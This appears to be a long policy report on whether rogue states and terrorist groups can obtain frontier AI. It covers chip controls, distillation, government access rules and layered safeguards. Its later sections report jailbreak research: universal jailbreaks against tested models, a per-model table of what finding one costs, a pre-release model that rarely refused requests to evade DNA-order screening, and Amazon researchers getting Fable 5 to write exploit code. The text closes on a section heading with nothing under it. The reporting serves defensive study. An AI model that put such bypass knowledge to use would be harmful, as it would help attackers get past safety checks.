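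North Korea may have less trouble finding the money than Iran. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, three times what Epoch AI estimates it cost to train Grok 4. But North Korea would have to use stolen cryptocurrency to buy tens of thousands of chips that no manufacturer is allowed to sell it, and then find the electricity to run them.

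North Korea also has unusual access to foreign expertise. It places thousands of computer workers in remote jobs under false names to earn money for the government, and some of them look for work at AI companies. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) describes one who interviewed with an AI organisation while a chatbot drafted his answers. About 20 other companies showed interest in him for AI development jobs the same day. Some of these workers have permission to steal their employers' technology. Even so, 38 North expects the government to keep adapting other people's tools, as it usually has, rather than developing its own.

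### Chip controls, smuggling and rented computers

American companies design most of the advanced AI chips that developers use, which gives the US government some control over sales almost everywhere. US sanctions block sales to Iran and North Korea, and United Nations resolutions prohibit electronics exports to North Korea. The rules for China are looser. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences for sales of the most powerful AI chips there, and it tightened the restrictions a year later. Chinese companies have still bought large numbers of slightly weaker chips legally, and chips that reach China can then be sent to other countries.

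Nvidia doesn't know where all its chips end up. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate committee in December 2026 that "knowing the end users is a very complicated problem," as quoted in Gulf News' *American chips, Iranian strikes*. The senators had asked him about Chang Guang, a Chinese satellite company that used Nvidia chips to train a system that analyses satellite images. Iran's Revolutionary Guard reportedly paid about $36.6 million for control of one of the company's satellites and used it to watch American bases, though China's foreign ministry denied that report. Nvidia said its sales to Chinese customers had followed the export rules.

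The case is weaker evidence of an AI transfer than the headlines made it sound, because nothing shows that Iran used the image-analysis system, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI* points out. But Chang Guang trained the system on only 16 of Nvidia's A800 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to commercial customers in China until 2023. Export controls can plausibly stop a country from collecting 100,000 chips, but not 16.

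Smuggling enough chips for a frontier training run would be harder. H100s usually come eight to a server, so 145,000 of them would mean about 18,000 servers, plus networking equipment and a steady supply of spare parts. Soliman thinks Iran can smuggle only small batches of older chips. No public evidence contradicts him, but successful smuggling leaves little evidence.

A government that can't import chips might rent them in another country. 38 North warned in a 2024 study that cloud computing, which lets customers use a provider's machines over the internet, could undermine sanctions that mainly cover physical goods. Data Center Dynamics, reporting on the study, noted that North Korea could hide behind shell companies. The large American providers block Iran, but a front company elsewhere might get an account with one of them or use a smaller provider.

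The disguise would work best for small jobs. Renting 100 chips for 30 days at $2 a chip-hour would cost about $144,000, which would not stand out among ordinary customers. That could be enough to adapt an existing model. Somebody renting 100,000 chips for 100 days would be among a provider's largest customers, and the provider would probably want to know who was paying. Rented computing therefore weakens chip controls considerably as a barrier to adapting models, but much less as a barrier to training a frontier model from scratch.

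### Will cheaper training bring it within reach?

Training an AI to a given level of ability takes less computing every year as researchers find better methods. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Their 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months means the requirement fell each year to between about a half and a fifth of its previous level.

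The difference between those rates matters a great deal for a poor state. The 1,300 chips that Iran's earmarked budget might buy have less than a hundredth of the capacity in the worked example, so the computing needed would have to halve about seven times before they could train a model to match Grok 4 in 100 days. That would take a little under three years at the fastest rate, about four and a half at the central estimate and eight at the slowest. Counting from Grok 4's release, Iran could train such a model somewhere between 2028 and 2033. Running the chips for a full year could bring that forward to between about 2027 and 2031.

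These dates depend on several shaky assumptions. They could be too early, because the trend may not have continued after 2023, and companies now keep many of their best methods secret, so a newcomer would learn some of them late or never. But chips are also improving, and a determined government could spend more than $115 million, which could bring the dates forward. Its model would still only match one from 2025, probably several years after others had far better ones.

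Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a finished model at a fixed level of performance falls much faster, by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. This helps someone who already has a copy of a model, but the estimate does not cover the cost of training one.

Large training runs are also becoming more common. Epoch AI dates the first known model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a fifth of Grok 4's total, to February 2025. On current trends, it expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Such a run costs around $100 million at today's rental prices. Epoch AI counts only publicly announced models, so its figures would miss a secret government project. As more organisations become able to do this work, more people will know how to do it.

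### Copying a stronger model's abilities

Distillation is a cheaper way to train a model. A developer puts many questions to a stronger model, called the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to answer the same way. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation takes less computing power because the student can learn from good answers without first producing many bad ones.

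Distillation still requires a decent model to start with. A few million answers aren't enough to teach an untrained model language, chemistry and programming, so developers normally distil into a model that has already learned from a vast amount of text. The student usually gains only some of the teacher's abilities.

In September 2026 Anthropic accused seven laboratories based in China of using networks of fraudulent accounts to distill Claude without permission since February, when it made its first accusations. It named Alibaba, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax, and gave the total number of exchanges for five of them. An exchange is one request and Claude's answer. The daily averages are calculated from Anthropic's totals.

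| Company | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |

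Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its allegations rely on its own account records, which outsiders cannot inspect. It says it has "high confidence" in its attributions, but linking a fraudulent account to a particular company takes judgement. The totals measure how much the companies allegedly collected, not how much better their models became. Anthropic claims that Alibaba used the answers to train several versions of its Qwen models, but it can't tell from its own logs what those models would have been like without the answers.

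Anthropic's claim that its safeguards do not carry over to a distilled copy is easier to accept. Anthropic's filters and account checks don't come with a distilled copy or a stolen one. If the distilled copy was trained on helpful answers, its training data contains few refusals, so it has little chance to learn when to refuse. The company that trains the copy can add its own safeguards, but a government that wanted the model for weapons work would not.

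Anthropic says its researchers found that a distilled model can help someone gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the answers it was trained on contain little about either. The company's explanation is that the model picks up general reasoning, which helps with nearly every subject. If so, blocking dangerous questions would not be enough to keep dangerous abilities out of a copy. Anthropic gave no figures, so it is hard to tell how large the effect is.

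Restrictions seem to have limited what the alleged copiers got. Anthropic saw no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or its predecessor Mythos Preview, which it had not released to the general public. According to Anthropic, Zhipu also tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up when the safeguards got in the way, and turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model.

Iran and North Korea would find distillation harder than a Chinese AI company does. All seven accused companies develop their own models, so they already had a good one to distil into and staff who could do it. North Korea has practice at creating false identities and passing online identity checks, which would help it collect answers, and it could train a downloaded model on them. But several of the accused companies publish their models' weights, so North Korea might not need to distil anything.

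### Terrorist groups

A terrorist group could not train a frontier model. The top funding band on Zhang's scale of resources starts at $10 million, and few groups could spend that much on one project. At $2 per chip-hour, $10 million would buy about one-seventieth of the computing in the worked example. If training costs keep falling at the rates Ho and colleagues estimated, that sum might pay for a run like Grok 4's sometime between about 2028 and 2032.

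Besides money, the group would need engineers who could earn very large salaries elsewhere and a computing provider that asked few questions. Any group able to arrange this could more easily use a model that someone else had trained. Distillation is less demanding, and a technically skilled cell could try it on a small scale, but it would still require someone else's model.

### States

Iran and North Korea cannot train a model to match today's frontier, and a shortage of chips holds them back more than a shortage of ideas. Either might train something like a 2025 model around 2030 if it made this a national priority. Both can already adapt a foreign model. They might also persuade a friendlier and better-equipped government to give or sell them a model, in which case the limits on their own chip imports would hardly matter.

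Both countries could already train narrow models. Chang Guang needed only 16 chips for its image-analysis system, and the drug-design software that Urbina and colleagues used to propose toxic molecules came from a small company, not a frontier laboratory. A state weapons programme might find such a specialised tool more useful than a general chatbot, since its scientists already have the background knowledge. Building one takes good data and expert staff more than money. Chip controls offer almost no protection against these tools.

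## How do companies and governments control who can use frontier AI?

A rogue state or terrorist group that cannot train its own frontier model has to use someone else's, and the owners of the best models choose their customers. They refuse to serve some countries, limit risky abilities to approved organisations, close suspicious accounts and can switch a model off. In 2026 the US government began to influence these choices, usually through informal pressure and once through an emergency order.

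### Why a few makers are easier to control than many

Some people argue that concentration in the AI industry limits the spread of dangerous AI. On this view, only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, so everybody else has to use those companies' closed models, and the companies can watch for misuse and cut people off. A government that wants stricter controls then has to deal with a handful of companies instead of millions of users.

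In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a national security policy for advanced AI. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI and later moved to Meta. They think the United States and China can deter each other because each could sabotage the other's AI projects. They consider terrorist groups and small pariah states too unpredictable to deter, so they want governments to control access to the chips that train models, the models' weights and the services through which people use them. Rival governments would have a reason to cooperate because none of them gains if terrorists get dangerous AI. The United States and Russia cooperated in a similar way in the 1990s to secure leftover Soviet weapons material.

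Access is less centralised in practice than the argument assumes. Anthropic also sells its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and other companies build them into their own products. When the US government restricted two Claude models in June 2026, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (National Law Review, 2026) warned businesses that their internal tools and automated agents might be sending requests to those models without anyone logging in to Anthropic. In such cases Anthropic knows which business is paying but may know nothing about the person who typed the question.

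A provider that wants to spot misuse also has to keep records of what its customers ask. Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days with its model Claude Fable 5 to study jailbreaks. It acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the change carried "real costs for us with customers".

These controls also depend on every capable developer keeping its weights private. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want an international agreement not to publish the weights of any AI with the skills of an expert virologist, but no such agreement exists.

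### Is an AI chip like enriched uranium?

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Both are hard to make and come from few producers, and officials can count them and check where they are. Sellers would need a licence for each shipment, inspectors would visit data centres, and manufacturers would design chips that report their location. As evidence that computing power matters a great deal to AI, they cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests.

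The comparison between AI chips and nuclear material works best for training a frontier model, which takes tens of thousands of chips working together, but it weakens over time. Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium for a bomb, so inspectors can use much the same rules for decades. By contrast, Ho and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability has been halving about every eight months, so a stock of chips too small to worry about this year may be large enough to be a concern a few years later.

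Chips also differ from uranium in that they produce a file, the model's weights, that anyone who has it can copy. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so officials who count chips learn little about who can use one. The closest nuclear parallel to the weights is probably the set of centrifuge designs that the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands in the 1970s. His network later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and customs officers could not get the drawings back. His customers still needed years to turn the designs into working equipment, and Libya never succeeded.

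The biggest difference between controlling fissile material and controlling frontier AI is that nobody can build a nuclear bomb without fissile material, whereas people have made chemical and biological weapons without AI. Governments that controlled all uranium and plutonium would prevent new nuclear weapons, but controlling every frontier model would remove only one source of help for weapon makers.

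Nearly every country has also joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. AI has no equivalent of either. The treaty and inspections did not stop North Korea, which announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

A better comparison for a company's closed model is a firm that makes DNA to order, which Hendrycks and colleagues also mention. The firm sees both the order and the customer, and it can refuse. Its checks, like an AI company's, work only if customers can't easily lie about who they are or go to a less careful supplier.

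### How companies choose their customers

The simplest control is to refuse service to a whole country. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in Iran, North Korea or China. This stops ordinary users more easily than it stops organisations. Anthropic alleges that Chinese companies used false accounts to get around the ban for months. North Korea also has experience using false identities.

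Banks have to verify their customers' identities, and Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to do the same before they unlock abilities that could help someone make a weapon. New anonymous accounts would get the strictest safeguards, while a virologist at a known institute could show why she needed more access. Identity checks also make bans more effective, because a banned user would need another identity to try again.

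Companies are still far from being able to verify every user. In June 2026 Anthropic had no reliable way to tell at login whether a user was American. Even a perfect check of nationality or employment wouldn't reveal what a user intended to do. Hendrycks and colleagues would relax safeguards for business customers, but a government that uses front companies to buy chips could also use one to buy access to AI.

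Companies now approve organisations one at a time for access to the riskiest AI abilities. Anthropic began doing this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. It gave the model to selected partners through Project Glasswing so they could repair their systems before attackers had anything comparable. In June, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners and released Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, to the public. It later split version 5.2 in the same way.

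OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak for its cybersecurity models. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Approving a few hundred organisations is much easier than checking millions of people, and it keeps the most useful version of a model away from lone amateurs and small cells. But an individual inside an approved organisation could still misuse the model. In biology, the people with the best reason to request access also have the skills most relevant to making a weapon. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who had permission to work with anthrax, mailed the letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before a trial, and some scientists doubt the conclusion.

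Companies can also close an account after they notice misuse, as Anthropic did with the scientists it said in September it had blocked, but this works only if they notice in time. In covert tests in spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, triggered refusals and account suspensions on Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They still got usable information for an attack from each within 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

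### Why Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5.21 p.m. that Friday, it received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Since the company couldn't check nationality quickly enough, it switched both models off for everybody.

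The government's letter did not detail its concern. After the dispute ended, Anthropic explained the cause more fully in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. The dispute was therefore about hacking, and neither of Anthropic's accounts mentioned chemical or biological weapons.

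Anthropic thought the finding was minor. It reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The company had an interest in saying so. But the government does not seem to have published a technical case of its own, so outsiders can't tell whether officials had other evidence or acted only on a report that looked alarming.

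Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let over 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, Fortune (2026) reported, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both models. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*.

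The suspension is the clearest evidence so far that a company can recall a closed model, even one that Anthropic says it had released to hundreds of millions of people. It was also crude, because to exclude foreigners Anthropic had to exclude Americans too, including partners who were using Mythos 5 to repair their own systems. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June could have got the same help from another company's model.

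### What governments can require

Lutnick's department had used its export control powers, in what the National Law Review article describes as the first known US use of them against a particular frontier model. Export controls were designed mainly for goods and technical data that leave the country. US law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which is why the order affected Anthropic's own staff.

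Ten days earlier President Trump had signed an order that seemed gentler. Under Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and to choose those partners together with officials. Under one clause, the order does not authorise any compulsory licence for new models. The clause limits only the powers the order creates, so it did not stop the Commerce Department from using export law.

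The order has a large gap on weapons of mass destruction because its test measures only hacking. A model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at finding software flaws would not be covered, although in practice the strongest general models tend to be good at both. Politico's sources said the government would vet only the top American products and exempt cheaper ones, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. A small terrorist cell seems more likely to use a cheap or free model than an expensive one.

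The voluntary arrangement quickly became hard to refuse. On 26 June OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the Trump administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company added that it did not think "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Three weeks later CNBC, citing two unnamed people, reported that officials were deciding which companies could have the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases, which is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's statement that his department had helped to "approve" Fable 5.

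The administration finished the detailed framework in August and has kept it secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether companies could share them with foreign governments. A Semafor columnist partly defended the secrecy. He thought the government mainly wanted early notice of new models' abilities in cyber attack and defence, which it had good reason to keep private, and that nobody yet knew how to certify a model as safe.

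American officials also test models under agreements with the developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does much of this work. According to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026), OpenAI, Google and others were submitting models for government review by June 2026, and the White House was pressing Meta to join. Testers can find weaknesses before the public gets a model, and they may have access to secret knowledge about weapons that the company lacks. A good review does not guarantee a release, however. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers rated both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5 as extraordinarily strong, yet the Commerce Department had banned foreigners from using the model.

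In late September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor what their models can do, hire outside auditors and set up an independent committee to oversee the work. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, reports that they have until the end of 2026 to appoint the auditors and internal teams, and that they want the committee to meet by 31 January 2027. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. None of the promises that iDNES.cz lists concerns who may use a model, so any effect on access would be indirect, for instance if an auditor found a company's account checks too weak.

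A new government body, the Super Intelligence Force, follows up the accord. Trump announced it in October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. It began work with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Clayton may let the industry write its own safety and security standards through a self-regulatory body, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. American stockbrokers have answered to a similar industry-funded regulator for decades, but the government supervises that regulator and the law requires brokers to join.

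The European Union has the clearest written powers. Its AI Act puts extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and it presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Grok 4 took about 50 times as many. The Act's preamble lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules, and it can ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers apply to the European market, so withdrawing a model there need not stop North Korea from using it. But a company has only one set of weights to protect and usually one set of filters, so if the Commission demanded better safeguards, they might improve everywhere.

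### The power this gives companies and governments

The main objection to these controls is that whoever decides who can use AI gains power over everyone else. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that trying to stop AI from spreading would concentrate it in a few companies and create single points of failure. They would do more to help society withstand misuse. Their warning applies to governments too, since officials who decide who gets the best AI can use that power to reward friends and punish critics.

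In a dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on the use of Claude in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). In March the government declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws, which let it bar contractors from using the company's products. A California court ruled in August that one designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, and Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider.

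In the Washington ruling, the judges counted it against Anthropic that the company had trained the model and could in theory send out changes to it, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The argument for concentration relies on a provider's power to alter or withdraw its model to keep it away from terrorists, but a customer that depends on the model, even a government, can see that power as a threat.

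Restrictions also keep useful tools from people who have done nothing wrong. A hospital in Kenya needs to repair its software as much as one in Ohio does, but the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were all American, and Anthropic was still negotiating over its foreign partners. The government has not published its criteria for choosing those organisations, which De Mooy (2026) criticises in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Biologists who work on vaccines may need answers about dangerous viruses that a cautious filter blocks. Investors also warned that the freeze on Anthropic's models helped Chinese competitors, whose models the US government has much less power to restrict.

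The usual reply to the complaint about lost benefits is that companies need to withhold very little. Fable 5's users lost some help with hacking and some harmless answers on related topics, but kept nearly everything else. If vetting works, the vaccine researcher also gets what is withheld from other users. This addresses much of the complaint, at least for people at institutions the companies recognise in countries they serve. It helps an independent researcher, or a university in a country the US government dislikes, less.

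On power, Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they are not proposing a monopoly. They compare three degrees of control and recommend the middle one:

| | Low control | Medium control | High control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds AI that could help make weapons | Everyone, including rogue states, through open weights | Several "responsible" states | One state |
| Government's role at home | None | Light rules, such as compulsory testing and clear liability | Government takes over the AI companies |
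| Protection of weights | Ordinary company security | Enough to stop well-financed terrorists | Enough to stop the most capable states |
| Comparable weapons policy | Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors | IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate | Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy |

The middle column avoids the worst concentration, since no single country would hold all the dangerous AI. But Hendrycks and colleagues don't explain who decides which states are responsible, and the history of the "rogue state" label suggests that the most powerful states would decide. Hendrycks and colleagues also prefer liability to licensing. A developer would share responsibility if someone used its model to help make a weapon of mass destruction. This would give developers a reason to improve their safeguards without giving officials a veto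 over each release.

Publishing the weights would not necessarily spread power evenly either. An organisation with 100,000 chips can run a downloaded model on a far larger scale than one with ten, so the richest companies and states would keep much of their advantage. Publication would benefit small users by preventing a provider from cutting off their access, but it would also prevent providers from cutting off terrorists.

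Clear legal rules would answer the objection better than any of these replies, because they would limit officials as well as users. De Mooy accepts that governments may review powerful models before release, but she wants published thresholds, deadlines and someone to hold responsible. The United States did something similar with encryption software, publishing the key lengths that triggered export controls while keeping its assessment methods secret. Anthropic also wants a legal process for blocking unsafe releases that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and it complained that the June order was none of these. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that leaders of both companies separately repeated their calls for stricter rules at the end of November. Congress would have reason to read their suggestions carefully,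 because large companies can afford to comply with rules that might keep smaller rivals out.

A strong AI law is unlikely before 2029 unless Trump stops opposing binding regulation. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs in the new Senate. But Trump could veto it, and Congress would then need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override the veto. The Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so even if they all voted together they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

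## Can rogue actors get past the safeguards on a company's model?

A skilled attacker can probably still get past the safeguards on any frontier model. This takes experts hours of work on the best-protected models, but others can be bypassed with techniques that anyone can look up. A rogue state or terrorist group could choose the company with the weakest safeguards, or ask for help that looks like ordinary science. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had caught people using Claude to work on missile software and on biology that could serve a weapons programme. Its filters had stopped some of that work and let the rest through.

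### The layers of protection

The safeguards that companies combine work in layers, and each layer has different blind spots.

The first safeguard is to train the model to refuse, by showing it many dangerous requests and rewarding it for declining them. This stops most people who ask openly, and it costs little to run. But the model may not refuse a request that doesn't resemble its training examples. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent of the requests in the company's own set of hacking jailbreaks, and that GPT-6 Astra, released about two months later, refused 91.5 per cent.

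A new model can also refuse fewer dangerous requests than earlier ones. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, received early versions of GPT-6.2 Astra in October 2026. In one test, SecureBio asks a model to help get dangerous orders past the checks that DNA manufacturers run. With OpenAI's separate biology filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1 per cent of these requests, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every request, and released the model on 17 November.

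In SecureBio's tests, the versions with the full set of safeguards blocked every request, so an ordinary user would not have noticed the fault. The fault would have mattered if someone had got past the filters, or if OpenAI had turned them off for an approved laboratory.

Filters are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that check requests and answers during a conversation and can cut it off. OpenAI also uses filters that examine the activity inside the model while it works. An attacker has to get past both the main model and the filter, and the company can improve the filter without retraining the main model. But each filter covers only the subjects its makers built it for. A filter for biological weapons may do nothing about missiles, and a strict one also blocks harmless questions on the same subject.

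Companies watch for patterns across conversations because a filter that checks one exchange at a time can't assess a whole project. A request for a piece of code may seem innocent by itself but alarming alongside fifty others from the same account. Anthropic describes an Iranian operator who used Claude to build software for spying on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards worked less consistently across the whole project. OpenAI has tried to improve this monitoring for GPT-6 Astra and says it also trained the model to behave differently with users it has flagged as high risk. However, some business customers have agreements under which the provider keeps no records to monitor.

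The last safeguard is to investigate and ban users. Staff look into suspicious accounts, link them to others, close them and share what they learn with governments and rival companies. They can notice signs of a user's purpose that a filter misses, such as a military institute's name in a grant application. But the user may have been getting answers for weeks before the ban, which only closes the account.

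The slower layers, such as account closures, matter because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose that refusals fail on 8.5 per cent of jailbreak attempts, as GPT-6 Astra's did in OpenAI's hacking test, and that a filter misses one in ten of those (an invented figure). Both then fail on 0.85 per cent of attempts. Somebody who makes 100 attempts has about a 57 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9915¹⁰⁰). If the company closes the account after ten attempts, the chance drops to about 8 per cent. The calculation treats each attempt as independent, which makes the safeguards look stronger than they are. A request that gets past the model may well get past the filter too, and attackers learn from their failures.

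### How much effort a general bypass takes

The most useful public measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, often with the developers' cooperation. Its testers pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of malicious requests. By December 2025 they had found one for every system they tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The jailbroken models' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

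Getting past the safeguards on some models now takes much longer. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. An expert got past the first system's safeguards in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new technique. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

Companies have built stronger safeguards for biology than for most other subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, reports that getting past the safeguards takes about five hours of work for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. AISI also found that some dangerous requests needed no jailbreak because the model answered them.

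More capable models aren't automatically harder to break. AISI compared models' scores on a test of difficult science questions with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition, and the test scores explained less than a tenth of the variation in resistance. Resistance seems to depend on how much a company spends on safeguards and whether it puts its best ones on the model in question. A company can therefore release a more capable model that is easier to misuse. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller sibling had lost some resistance to jailbreaks. It adjusted which risky requests the models refuse. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz considers this a partial remedy.

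AISI's seven-hour figure does not show how long a terrorist group would need. AISI's testers are specialists, and they sometimes get help that an outsider would not. For one round of tests, OpenAI gave them unreleased versions of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse and a view of its safety monitor's reasoning. It also switched off some protections and enforcement so that they could examine the other protections. An outsider would also risk losing their account. However, the figure covers only the effort of finding a bypass. Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, others can copy it until the company notices and fixes it.

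FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, measured cost instead of hours. In July 2026 it ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models, using only techniques that were already public. The attacks covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and hacking threats. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one of these fields. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) gives the results:

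| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random search | From expert-guided search | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The two zeros are consistent with AISI's claim to have broken everything it tested, because AISI's experts invent new attacks, whereas FAR.AI recombined old ones. FAR.AI describes its test as a minimum that any frontier model should pass. Amazon's researchers had already found a narrower way past Fable 5's safeguards against hacking, which led to the model's suspension in June. Successors to all four models have come out since July, and the results may not hold for them.

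The model with the weakest safeguards matters most, because a rogue actor can choose which one to use. A group with no jailbreaking experts could have spent a few hundred dollars on Grok or Gemini instead of Claude. One company's safeguards can't prevent that unless its model can do something dangerous that the others can't. In December 2026, the AI safety testing company Gray Swan launched a public tracker, which showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

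How much a jailbreak helps a rogue actor also depends on how useful the model's unfiltered answers are. SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its filters off, on difficult practical problems in virology, and it scored about 61 per cent, against a baseline of 21.6 per cent for human experts. AISI found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus as people with only the internet (the 95 per cent interval, or something like it, is 2.8 to 7.9). But the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial used models without safety filters, and they finished the work no more often than the other participants. A jailbreak would give a novice roughly what those volunteers had, but with a newer model.

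Developers are starting to rate bypasses on this basis. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking. It gives scores from zero to three for what an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The attacker's gain limits the overall rating, so a bypass that offers nothing beyond what other tools already provide can't rank as severe. The bypass that led the US government to restrict Fable 5 would have scored low if Anthropic was right that weaker models could find the same software flaws. The Forum has asked people not to rely on the draft yet.

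### Five biology cases

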